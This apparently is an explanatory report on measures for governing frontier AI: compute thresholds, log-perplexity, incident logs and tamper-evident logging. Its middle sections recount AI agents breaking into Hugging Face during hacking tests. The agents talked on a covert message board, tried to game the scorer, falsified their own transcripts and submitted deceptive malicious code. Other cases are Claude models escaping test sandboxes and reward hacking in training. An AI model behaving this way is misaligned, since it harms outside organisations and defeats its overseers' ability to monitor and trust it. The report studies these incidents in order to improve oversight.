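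Run-time gains also take a lot of compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* discusses experiments in which a model made many attempts at each problem. The compute needed grew roughly exponentially as the share of problems solved rose from about 20 to 80 per cent. If every ten points tripled the compute, for example, the whole rise would multiply it by 729. A thief who copied a model's weights would therefore get its full capability only with enough hardware to run it at length. Making many attempts also works best where answers are easy to check, as with code that can be tested.

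### How a fixed threshold drifts

Even without longer reasoning, the capability developers can get from a given amount of training compute rises over time. Researchers keep finding better model designs, training methods and ways of selecting data, so developers need less compute each year to reach the same level. Published estimates of this gain in algorithmic efficiency range from about 3 to 6 times a year, with wide margins of error.

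If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 would match one that needed 9 × 10²⁵ in 2024. A developer could also reach the capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 with 1.1 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold it would once have crossed. If the factor is 6 a year, the same capability would take less than 3 × 10²³ FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this trend as the most widely discussed structural threat to governance based on compute. Regulation may add to it slightly. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that thresholds give developers another reason to use less compute, although most already have strong commercial reasons to do so.

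An obvious correction is to multiply a training total by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. Researchers call the result effective compute. A run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 would count as 1.8 × 10²⁶ in 2024 terms if efficiency had tripled each year, but as 7.2 × 10²⁶ if it had grown sixfold each year. A legal duty cannot sensibly depend on a number so open to dispute. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute, partly because researchers disagree about which performance measure to calibrate it to. They think it is more useful inside companies, which have the data to calculate it.

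Lowering the threshold each year would keep it at a constant level of capability, but the number of models above it is already growing fast. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. A lower threshold would add more, many of them from small companies and universities. Heim and Koessler see reasons to move the threshold in either direction. Regulators might lower it as algorithms improve, or raise it if tests showed that the models just above it were harmless or if society got better at defending itself against misuse.

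Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with one set at a percentile of the models released each year, and would combine compute with several measures of performance. A percentile would keep the share of models under scrutiny constant, however dangerous or harmless that year's models were. Heim and Koessler also consider a threshold that moves automatically, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, but they would let regulators override it.

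### OpenAI's proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI published the essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that developers compare their models by log-perplexity. Log-perplexity is the loss in Heim and Koessler's chain, measured on text the model has not seen in training. Because it comes one step after compute there, it reflects any improvement in algorithms or data that makes the model predict better.

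To calculate it, the developer runs the model over the text and notes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. Suppose the text is a short line of code, `return total / count`, and each word or symbol is one token:

| Actual next token | Probability from an older model | Probability from a newer model |
|---|---|---|
| `return` | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| `total` | 0.25 | 0.50 |
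| `/` | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| `count` | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Log-perplexity | 1.15 | 0.80 |

The log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. For the older model it is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 + 2.30) ÷ 4, or 1.15. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 0. Perplexity is the exponential of the log-perplexity, which is 3.2 for the older model and 2.2 for the newer one. The older model was about as uncertain as if it had to choose between 3.2 equally likely tokens each time.

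OpenAI's test text comes from its own codebase. Pachocki gives approximate values for several base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. He does not state the base of the logarithm. If he used natural logarithms, the usual choice, each value corresponds to the typical probability (a geometric mean) in the third column.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
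|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | New results on open problems in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Further major capabilities, not yet known |

Pachocki argues that pretraining creates most of a model's abilities and that later training mainly brings them out. He also argues that tests of particular skills soon become useless. GPT-2 would have failed most of today's tests, and models around GPT-4 had largely mastered those of GPT-2's time. OpenAI has tracked log-perplexity throughout. Pachocki thinks it conceivable that AI systems will begin to make large discoveries about pretraining themselves as soon as 2027. If they did, a threshold on training compute would become less informative, but log-perplexity would still reflect the improvement.

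He wants developers to agree on common limits, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they reach a stated safety milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or program reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects current methods of checking models to work less well as log-perplexity approaches 0.70, and models to recognise more often that they are being tested. He does not say where the first limit should be, or who would decide that a company had reached the milestone.

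The published values also suggest how soon such a limit could matter. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a study from the non-profit evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A developer at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in about five months at the newer rate, compared with nearly three years at the older one. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI doing the work.

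### Doubts about the number

The acceleration could partly be an artefact. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI admits it has little held-out text. thezvi doubts that this explains the shape of the curve. Still, OpenAI published figures for only 13 models, all tested on one company's code, so a few unusual results could shift the slope or the date of the break.

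Tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, may also distort log-perplexity. Suppose one model's tokeniser keeps the word "unhappiness" whole, and the model gives it a probability of 0.25. Its log-perplexity on the word is 1.39. A second model's tokeniser splits the word in two, and the model gives each part a probability of 0.5. The second model also gives the whole word a probability of 0.25, but its log-perplexity is only 0.69, because log-perplexity is averaged over the two tokens. OpenAI changed to a tokeniser with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi raises the concern that the published figures may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer tokens, each harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide some of the progress after GPT-4.

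The usual remedy is to divide the total uncertainty by the number of bytes in the text, which is the same for every model. "Unhappiness" takes 11 bytes, and both models need 2 bits to identify it, so both score 0.18 bits per byte. Taylor and McCoy, in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, propose another correction for tokenisers and use it to compare models from different developers. Tokenisers are therefore the easiest of the measure's problems to solve, although O'Shei (2026) makes them one of his two main objections in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*.

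The test text is a harder problem. Pachocki admits that code is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on. The same could be true of a competitor's model trained mainly on other material, and OpenAI's models may have an advantage on code written in OpenAI's style. Microsoft has nevertheless made one direct comparison, testing its MAI-2 Base model on the same text with OpenAI's permission. It reported 0.819, which it described as close to the result for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This was possible because Microsoft uses the same tokeniser and had access to OpenAI's test text. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, called that access a special case and expects comparisons with other companies to need different texts and to be measured in bits per byte.

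thezvi also wants Anthropic and Google to publish their scores, even if nobody can compare them across companies at first, because the trend within one family of models is already informative. He thinks US securities law may be holding Anthropic back, as it had recently sold shares to the public and could say little about its business until mid-December.

Pachocki concedes that log-perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. It also has a floor above zero, because nobody could predict every token of a program with certainty. He does not know where that floor is, which makes reductions hard to interpret. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered log-perplexity by 0.08, and a later step from 0.76 to 0.68 would lower it by the same amount. If the floor were 0.60, the earlier step removed about a fifth of the avoidable error and the later one would remove half. If the floor were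 0.30, the earlier step removed about an eighth and the later one would remove about a sixth. Pachocki expects smaller reductions to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor, so a limit that looks cautious today might be too loose.

A better score also doesn't always mean more correct predictions. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the less accurate of two models can have the better perplexity. Suppose one model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 in nine cases out of ten and 0.001 in the tenth. Another gives it 0.7 in eight cases and 0.3 in two, where it gives a wrong token a higher probability. The first model is right more often, but its log-perplexity is worse, at 0.79 against 0.53, because it gave the correct token such a low probability in the tenth case. This should matter less over millions of tokens and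 when scores differ widely, but it is a reason for caution when two models' scores are close.

Log-perplexity is as uncertain a guide to danger as compute. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which values. He extrapolated his window of 0.68 to 0.70 from a few models, so Hooker's complaint about unjustified thresholds applies to it too. O'Shei would prefer that developers test in an isolated environment whether a model completes dangerous tasks and stays within its permissions.

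### Which measure says more?

| | Training compute | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | A calculation from figures the developer already has | A short run of the base model over a test text |
| Earliest figure | A good estimate before training | A forecast before training, a measurement once it is under way |
| Comparison between developers | Needs common counting rules | Needs a common text, and a common tokeniser or a correction for it |
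| Check from outside | Possible through a cloud provider, without seeing the model | Needs the base model and text it has not seen |
| Main omissions | Better algorithms and data, run-time compute | Later training, run-time compute |

Compute totals and tests of the base model differ little in cost, since a model with a trillion active parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to process 10 million tokens, or roughly 14 hours of work for one H100 at ordinary utilisation. The clearest advantage of compute is that it is easier to check. Most companies never release their base models, so an outsider would have to test one inside the company or trust the company's figure. If the outsider hands over the test text, the developer could train on it and spoil the next measurement. Choosing a fresh text each time would prevent that, but results from different years would no longer be directly comparable.

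Log-perplexity is a better measure than compute when algorithms are improving. A METR employee whom thezvi quotes, speaking for himself, considers it a much better basis for slowing development than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A limit on log-perplexity would not need to be corrected each year for efficiency gains. But the developer would have to monitor log-perplexity during training and be ready to stop a run that was going better than expected.

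Neither measure captures what happens after pretraining. thezvi reads the graph as showing that GPT-5.2 scores about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from later training and reasoning. On the same reading, GPT-4.5 scores about the same as the much later GPT-5.5. Log-perplexity would therefore rank GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.2, as training compute ranks it above GPT-5, although the later model was more capable in each case. A regulator who used either measure as a first filter would still need to test the capabilities of models that had improved since pretraining.

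Training compute and log-perplexity would be more informative together. If a developer reported both for each base model, a regulator could see whether log-perplexity was falling because the developer used more compute or because its methods had improved. Competitors could see this too. Heim and Koessler warned in 2024 that publishing effective compute alongside ordinary training compute might expose a company's algorithmic progress, and publishing log-perplexity alongside it carries the same risk. Pachocki's essay gives no training compute for any of OpenAI's models.

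## What can logs reveal about what happened inside a developer?

An investigator needs logs to learn that a model broke into another company's computers during a test, because compute totals and log-perplexity would not show it. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two detailed reports published on 26 August reconstruct the events from records that the agents left behind: OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees wrote the second report with a researcher from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI.

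### Four kinds of log

| Log | Typical entries | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training log | Loss at each step, data used, restarts, checkpoints, scores in reinforcement learning | When did the model pick up a behaviour, and what encouraged it? |
| Evaluation log | Every attempt at every task, with settings and result | How did the model get its score? |
| Agent transcript | Inputs, written reasoning, tool calls, outputs | What did this agent do, and what reasons did it write down? |
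| Access and approval log | Log-ins, permissions, changes to systems, decisions | Who or what entered a system, and who allowed it? |

A training log is mostly a long list of numbers. If the loss suddenly jumps, an engineer can look up which text the model was processing, return to the last good checkpoint and skip that text. An investigator can use the same entries to work out which data the model had been trained on by a given checkpoint.

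In reinforcement learning, the log also holds the model's attempts and their scores, so it can show how a behaviour developed. After the break-in, OpenAI reviewed the training runs behind the research model that did most of the damage. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high score, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI also found that agents probed the systems around them more and more often during one run. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly level in that run, so counting messages alone would have missed a sharp rise in serious cases, such as passing on data that the recipient should not have had.

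Evaluation logs need to record every attempt, because reporting only the best one can mislead. A model with only a 1.5 per cent chance of success at each attempt would, on average, match Larkfield's 14 practice break-ins out of 100 if it had ten attempts at each task and the company counted a task as solved when any attempt succeeded. An auditor with the full log could tell whether the model had one attempt at each task or ten.

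Records of failed attempts can also help explain misbehaviour. The OpenAI agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test in which an agent has to break into a target program through one specified weakness. OpenAI's results from many attempts showed that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks were 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets are impossible to break into through the specified weakness. Their estimate may be higher than the share of unsolved tasks because a model can sometimes succeed by another route.

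An agent transcript gives far more detail about a single event than an audit log does. Larkfield's audit log records that coding agent 7 changed a time limit in scoring code. In the transcript, the agent might have written that slow tests were failing for no good reason, or that a longer limit would raise its own score.

Access and approval logs record what both software and people do. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. OpenAI's report gives this decision but not the reason for it. An approval entry of the kind Ojewale and colleagues propose would include both.

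### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent system was responsible, and it reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). But these records came from Hugging Face's own systems and did not show which model was behind the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* says the company reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible.

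OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection on 20 July by comparing records, and neither company's logs would have been enough alone. OpenAI's staff were investigating an alert about their own systems when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because an intruder had taken them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation.

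OpenAI then invited METR and Redwood to study the agents' behaviour. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and interviewed nine of its researchers. They investigated which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, whether they worked together and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later.

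OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but the agents found a place in shared software where they could leave messages. METR calls this the message board. About 1,200 agents used it to post more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

These three figures are not equally reliable. The number of agents comes from a simple text search, which found 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the message board. The number of messages comes from a copy of the board with 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. The investigators pieced these entries together into about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. The figure of 700 is less certain because the investigators had a language model read every transcript and judge whether the agent attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly in support of the attack, such as searching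 for exposed passwords.

The finding about motive required more interpretation. OpenAI describes the break-in as an attempt to cheat by finding the answers to the test, but METR concludes that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the automatic scorer worked. Many had decided that their task was impossible, in which case there would be no genuine solution to steal. They already knew how to produce the "flag", the data that proves a successful break-in, but they wrote that the scorer would probably read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They therefore looked for evidence of how it decided.

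METR's explanation better fits OpenAI's own count, in which nearly all the tasks under discussion were ones no model had solved. Agents could have had both motives, and some did download test material. But the difference matters for prevention, because removing the impossible tasks would take away much of an agent's reason to fool the scorer, while hiding the answers more carefully would do little to stop it. OpenAI's scorer did not actually check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have submitted the flags they had.

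### How much of the record did the investigators have?

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, and soon afterwards about 200 more. Its staff had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search finds only what the staff already know to look for, though it seems a sensible way to choose transcripts.

The investigators tested the selection of transcripts they had by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators could trace only three of these to a transcript they had. OpenAI later traced six of the fifteen with a more careful search. It also repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the investigators' transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

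For the final visit, OpenAI supplied every transcript that matched the text search for the message board, which brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators repeated their test with another 100 messages. They found the exact action behind 93 and probably the right agent for another six. METR concludes that its transcripts came from the agents behind "well over 95%" of activity on the board. A sample of this size can't support a much stronger claim, because even if the true share were 95 per cent, a result at least this good would turn up about once in 27 tries.

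Even for the right agents, the transcripts were incomplete. Some broke off early, and others had gaps because the agent's virtual machine had reset to an earlier state. METR estimates that it had a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, which matters when hundreds of agents are responding to one another. The investigators estimated the missing times by spacing actions evenly between the moments when an agent had checked a clock.

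The fuller set changed the findings as well as the confidence in them. The investigators learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contained falsified entries. All the falsifications they found were small tests, but more skilful ones would be harder to find.

METR did not assess whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate, because these questions were outside the agreed scope. Some of the data also remains unexplained. For example, the investigators do not know why a large share of the agents, including all the central coordinators that METR had identified, stopped at almost the same moment early on 12 July.

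### How long did it take anyone to notice?

The first confirmed leak of internal data from Hugging Face's systems was at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. The alert that led OpenAI to the agents came more than eight days later, at 12:03 on 19 July, and OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face the next day. Hugging Face had shut the agents out about a week earlier. The alert was partly luck, because it concerned a separate intrusion by agents into OpenAI's own systems.

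This delay is the detection lag, the time between an event and the moment when someone responsible learns of it. Any delay in telling outsiders comes on top. Two other cases from 2026 suggest that nine days was not unusually long:

| Case | Event | Developer learned of it | Developer told those outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (public) |
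| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September (government) |
| Anthropic's evaluations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July (public) |

The developer learned of the incident involving the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, between 44 and 74 days after it happened. The government learned of it after 84 days, so at least ten of those days were a delay in reporting. The Anthropic case began with tests of hacking ability that should have run in sealed environments. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes how Claude models reached the open internet and then entered the real systems of outside organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that there were three such organisations and that the faulty tests dated back to April,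 so Anthropic disclosed the earliest of these events at least 91 days after it happened. It is not possible to tell from the dates alone how much of that time passed before anyone at Anthropic noticed.

A long lag can have three causes. The developer may never have recorded the event, no one may have read the record, or someone may have read it without telling the people who could act. More logging helps only when the record is missing. The dates alone don't show which cause explains the lag in the Medicare and Anthropic cases, but OpenAI's report gives enough detail to identify it in the Hugging Face case.

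Missing records played a small part. METR estimates that about 3 to 4 per cent of the activity was lost to resets, and the surviving transcripts contain open discussion of cheating and the attack.

OpenAI missed the warning signs largely because the agents' records went unread. It already had automated monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but it had used them mainly on its employees' coding agents and not on research runs like this one. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, given how explicit the agents were, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. It also does not report how many false alarms the same monitors would raise on an ordinary day.

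The remaining failure was in communication. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders traced the network alert to agents exchanging messages, but the run continued. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity brought down an internal service, another investigation found that agents had gained administrator control over it. OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses it knew of, but restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The report admits that the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered.

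The lag was about 55 days counting from the first sighting by OpenAI's own staff, around 26 May, or 23 days counting from the alert of 27 June. The nine-day figure is correct for the break-in itself, but it makes the company look more attentive than it was.

### Checking a developer's own list of incidents

METR had been collecting such cases before the Hugging Face break-in. The Decoder counts dozens of incidents in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. After the break-in, METR called on companies to log misbehaviour systematically and have the most serious cases investigated, preferably by outsiders.

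On 14 October 2026, METR proposed a way to assess alignment, meaning how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends. An assessor would survey the developer's internal record of misbehaviour, then test whether that record understates the risk. The test is essential because a short list of incidents could mean either that the model behaves well or that the developer rarely looks for misbehaviour.

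A random sample can distinguish the two. Suppose Larkfield lists 40 incidents from a year in which its agents produced a million transcripts. An assessor reads 5,000 transcripts chosen at random and finds ten similarly serious incidents, none of them on the list. The true total is then probably about 2,000, so Larkfield has caught around 2 per cent of them. METR's test with random messages used the same logic to check whether a set of transcripts was complete.

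Sampling is much less useful for rare events. If the assessor found nothing in 3,000 random transcripts, she could be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below one in a thousand, but Larkfield could still have had nearly a thousand incidents among its million transcripts. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims for developers to establish: that no model has ever tried to subvert its developer's controls during internal use, that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, and that monitors would detect reasoning about it. A sample can't prove the first claim, because it can't rule out rare cases. The last claim matters most here, because even a full automated search proves little unless the assessor knows how often it would miss a real case.

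An assessor needs access to transcripts that the company's monitors did not flag. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, lists the records that OpenAI has promised Apollo for the start of its assessment. They include training data, evaluation results, the monitoring systems and the behaviours those systems flagged. The list does not explicitly include unflagged transcripts, although Apollo may receive some under another heading.

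Tests can also make a model look better or worse than it is in real use when the model recognises them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes models that often reason about how a test works. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, though one might expect the opposite from a model that behaves well only when watched. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use.

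The amount of reading is enormous. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long, for three investigators to read in six days. Spread evenly, that would be 72 transcripts a day for each investigator, with less than seven minutes per transcript in an eight-hour day. But about 1,000 of the transcripts were available only for the last two days.

Even if the average length was only a million tokens, the total was 1.3 billion. A person who reads 250 words a minute can read about 160,000 tokens in a working day, so reading everything once would take one person about 8,100 working days, or about 1,350 people six days. At the highest speed OpenAI allowed, 400 million tokens a minute, a language model could process the same text in just over three minutes. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI provided free.

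### The limits of reading transcripts

The investigators had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. They ran twelve searches over all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or deleting messages. For each passage it picked out, the model wrote an explanation and rated the passage's importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then summarised the results. The output ran to well over a thousand pages, and for several searches the investigators did not have time to read much of it.

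The automated readers made mistakes that a careful person probably would not have made. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for falsified entries missed some known cases, including one by the agent that had started the main message board.

Some errors favoured the agents. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The reader's summary did not make the deception clear. When the investigators asked a second reader to check, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound worse than it was, partly because the other agents on the board had approved it. METR worries that its anecdotes may be too charitable to the agents, or may make them look better organised than they were.

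Definitions affect the numbers too. METR reports that at least 20 per cent of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier searches used looser criteria and also counted some attempts to tamper with the scorer. They gave a figure of about 50 per cent.

The model that reads the transcripts might also mislead on purpose. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that later read the transcripts. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but is not confident that it would have. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues conclude more generally in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that evaluators have to evaluate their reading tools as well. They could have people label a random set of passages first, then measure how many the model gets wrong. Using a model from a different developer might reduce the risk of collusion, but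 the company would have to let a competitor's system read its transcripts.

Better readers would still depend on what the agents wrote. The reasoning in these transcripts appears unusually frank. Agents made detailed plans to falsify their actions, but METR found no sign that they tried to disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" METR suggests that the agents may have been frank because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their written reasoning. If so, a different training method could remove that frankness, and investigators could not assume that another company's transcripts were as frank.

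Even frank reasoning may leave out the cause of an action. Many agents wrote that they joined the attack to help the others and that what they learned would be useful to everyone. But OpenAI had trained the research model to work with other agents, and it found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using improvised channels. An agent might have joined out of habit and written a reason that sounded appropriate. Investigators could test this by restarting the model from the same point in the transcript, removing the other agents' appeals for help, and seeing whether it still joined. METR could not run that experiment on the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

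## How can a log be made complete and hard to alter?

After the hacking case, somebody at Larkfield might want to reword the entry of 2 April, which records that the safety lead waived the second round of cyber tests. In an ordinary text file, the change might leave no trace, but cryptography can make it detectable with little effort. An event that nobody logged is harder to detect, because an investigator needs a record of it from another source.

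### Chaining the entries

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data. The same data always produce the same hash, and changing one character produces a completely different one. SHA-256, a common standard, always produces a 32-byte hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

A hash chain links the entries of a log by using each entry's hash in the calculation of the next. Here are three entries from Larkfield's log, with invented hashes of four characters:

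| Entry | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|
| 30 March: test software completed the first round of cyber tests | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 April: safety lead waived the second round | 7c1e | b930 |
| 9 April: release manager put the model on sale | b930 | 42da |

The program calculates the second hash from the text of the second entry and the previous hash, 7c1e. Suppose a forger changes "waived" to "completed" in the second entry. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets e58f instead of b930. The forger can replace b930 with e58f, but the third entry still has b930 as its previous hash. Correcting that changes the third entry's own hash, perhaps from 42da to 91f7, so the forger has to correct every later entry too.

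A computer can redo all of this in seconds, even for a million entries. The forged chain is then consistent, and the auditor can detect the change only if she knows that the last hash used to be 42da. Larkfield therefore has to give its latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals, before anyone has a reason to change the log. The outsider keeps only 32 bytes each time and doesn't need to see the entries.

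In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested this on a log of 10,000 simulated agent actions. With a chain alone, their checker detected a changed or deleted entry at nine of the ten positions they tried, missing only the last entry, which has no successor. It detected none of ten forked histories, in which a second version of the log diverges from the first but is internally consistent. It detected all ten when it could compare the histories with hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls.

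Larkfield could also send its hashes to an auditor, a timestamping company or a public log service. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a blockchain worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance whom to trust. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design for controlling agents' access to outside services, spreads the copies more widely by sending the latest hash to a service whenever an agent uses it.

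Larkfield can still rewrite anything it has logged since it last lodged a hash. At one entry a second and one hash per 1,000 entries, that is up to about 17 minutes of activity. More frequent hashes cost more, but the price depends mainly on where the company lodges them. For 100,000 entries and one hash per 100, Bindschaedler and colleagues projected a cost of $6,885 on Ethereum, a large blockchain, and $2.30 on a network built on top of it. A company could also delay lodging a hash until it had finished editing, so somebody has to check that each hash arrives on time.

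Lodged hashes protect a log only if someone checks the log against them. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a log designed on the assumption that its keeper is dishonest. Auditors regularly demand proof that the newest hash extends the same history as the earlier ones, and they compare hashes with one another. If they didn't compare hashes, Larkfield could give its auditor one version of the log and a regulator another, undetected.

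### Checking one entry in a million

To check the waiver with a hash chain, an auditor has to work through every later entry up to the next lodged hash. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. The program hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash remains. Larkfield lodges this hash, called the root.

Suppose the log has four entries, A, B, C and D. To show that C is in it, Larkfield gives the auditor C, the hash of D, and the joint hash of A and B. The auditor hashes C, combines the result with D's hash, and combines that with the joint hash of A and B. If the final hash matches the lodged root, C is genuine, because Larkfield could not have found a different entry that leads to the same root.

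Doubling the length of the log adds only one hash to this proof. A million entries is about twenty doublings of a single entry, so checking one of them takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) states that the length of the proof grows with the logarithm of the number of entries. In a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach needed a proof of 3 kilobytes where a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. The auditor can also check the waiver without reading the rest of the log, which helps if other entries are confidential.

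A successful check proves only that the entry has not changed since Larkfield lodged the root. The entry could still have been false when it was written. In tests for *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026), a log attributed some agents' actions to another party, and a hash chain would have preserved the wrong name. The check also does not prove that the log includes every event.

### Events that nobody entered

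Numbering the entries is the simplest precaution. If entry 4,117 comes directly after entry 4,115, one is missing. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a log that will not open if its numbers have a gap. The log also gives a signed receipt to whoever made the request behind an entry, who can later use it to demand to see the entry. Numbering does not reveal events that never reached the log, because they were never given a number.

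Regular entries help an auditor notice when someone switches off the recorder. The recorder in *Agent Authenticator* signs a "heartbeat" entry at intervals. If Larkfield's recorder added one every minute, and the log had none between 02:00 and 02:11, an auditor would know that the recorder had stopped for about ten minutes. She could ask who stopped it, but she could not learn from the log what the agents did in the meantime.

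Heartbeats continue as normal if an action bypasses the recorder. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that no test of an agent's own log can rule this out. For example, an agent might send three emails in a month, all with a person's approval, or it might also send a fourth without approval and never log it. The agent's log is the same in both cases, down to the hashes and signatures, so it cannot confirm that a person approved every email. The paper also cites an experiment with 28 omissions and fabrications in a log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software detected all 28.

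A log can be checked for completeness by reconciling it with an independent record, which means checking that every item in each also appears in the other. The second record could come from a network gateway that all outside traffic has to pass, or from the operating system. *AgentSpy* (2026) uses system-level records of the programs an agent starts, the files it opens for reading and writing, and the computers it contacts.

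Suppose Larkfield compares one night's gateway records with the tool calls in its agents' logs that should have opened a connection:

| Item | Number |
|---|---|
| Connections that the gateway recorded | 1,200 |
| Tool calls in the agents' logs | 1,180 |
| Connections that match a tool call | 1,165 |
| Connections with no tool call | 35 |
| Tool calls with no connection | 15 |

The totals differ by only 20, but 50 items have no match. Larkfield's engineers find that the 15 unmatched tool calls failed before they reached the network, and that 28 of the 35 unmatched connections were routine software updates. An investigator would start with the remaining seven. If another 20 logged calls had failed in the same way, the totals would have been equal, and anyone who compared only the totals would have found nothing wrong.

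Each tool call needs an identifier that also appears in the gateway's record, and Larkfield needs a rule for calls that open several connections. The gateway also misses any traffic that leaves by another route.

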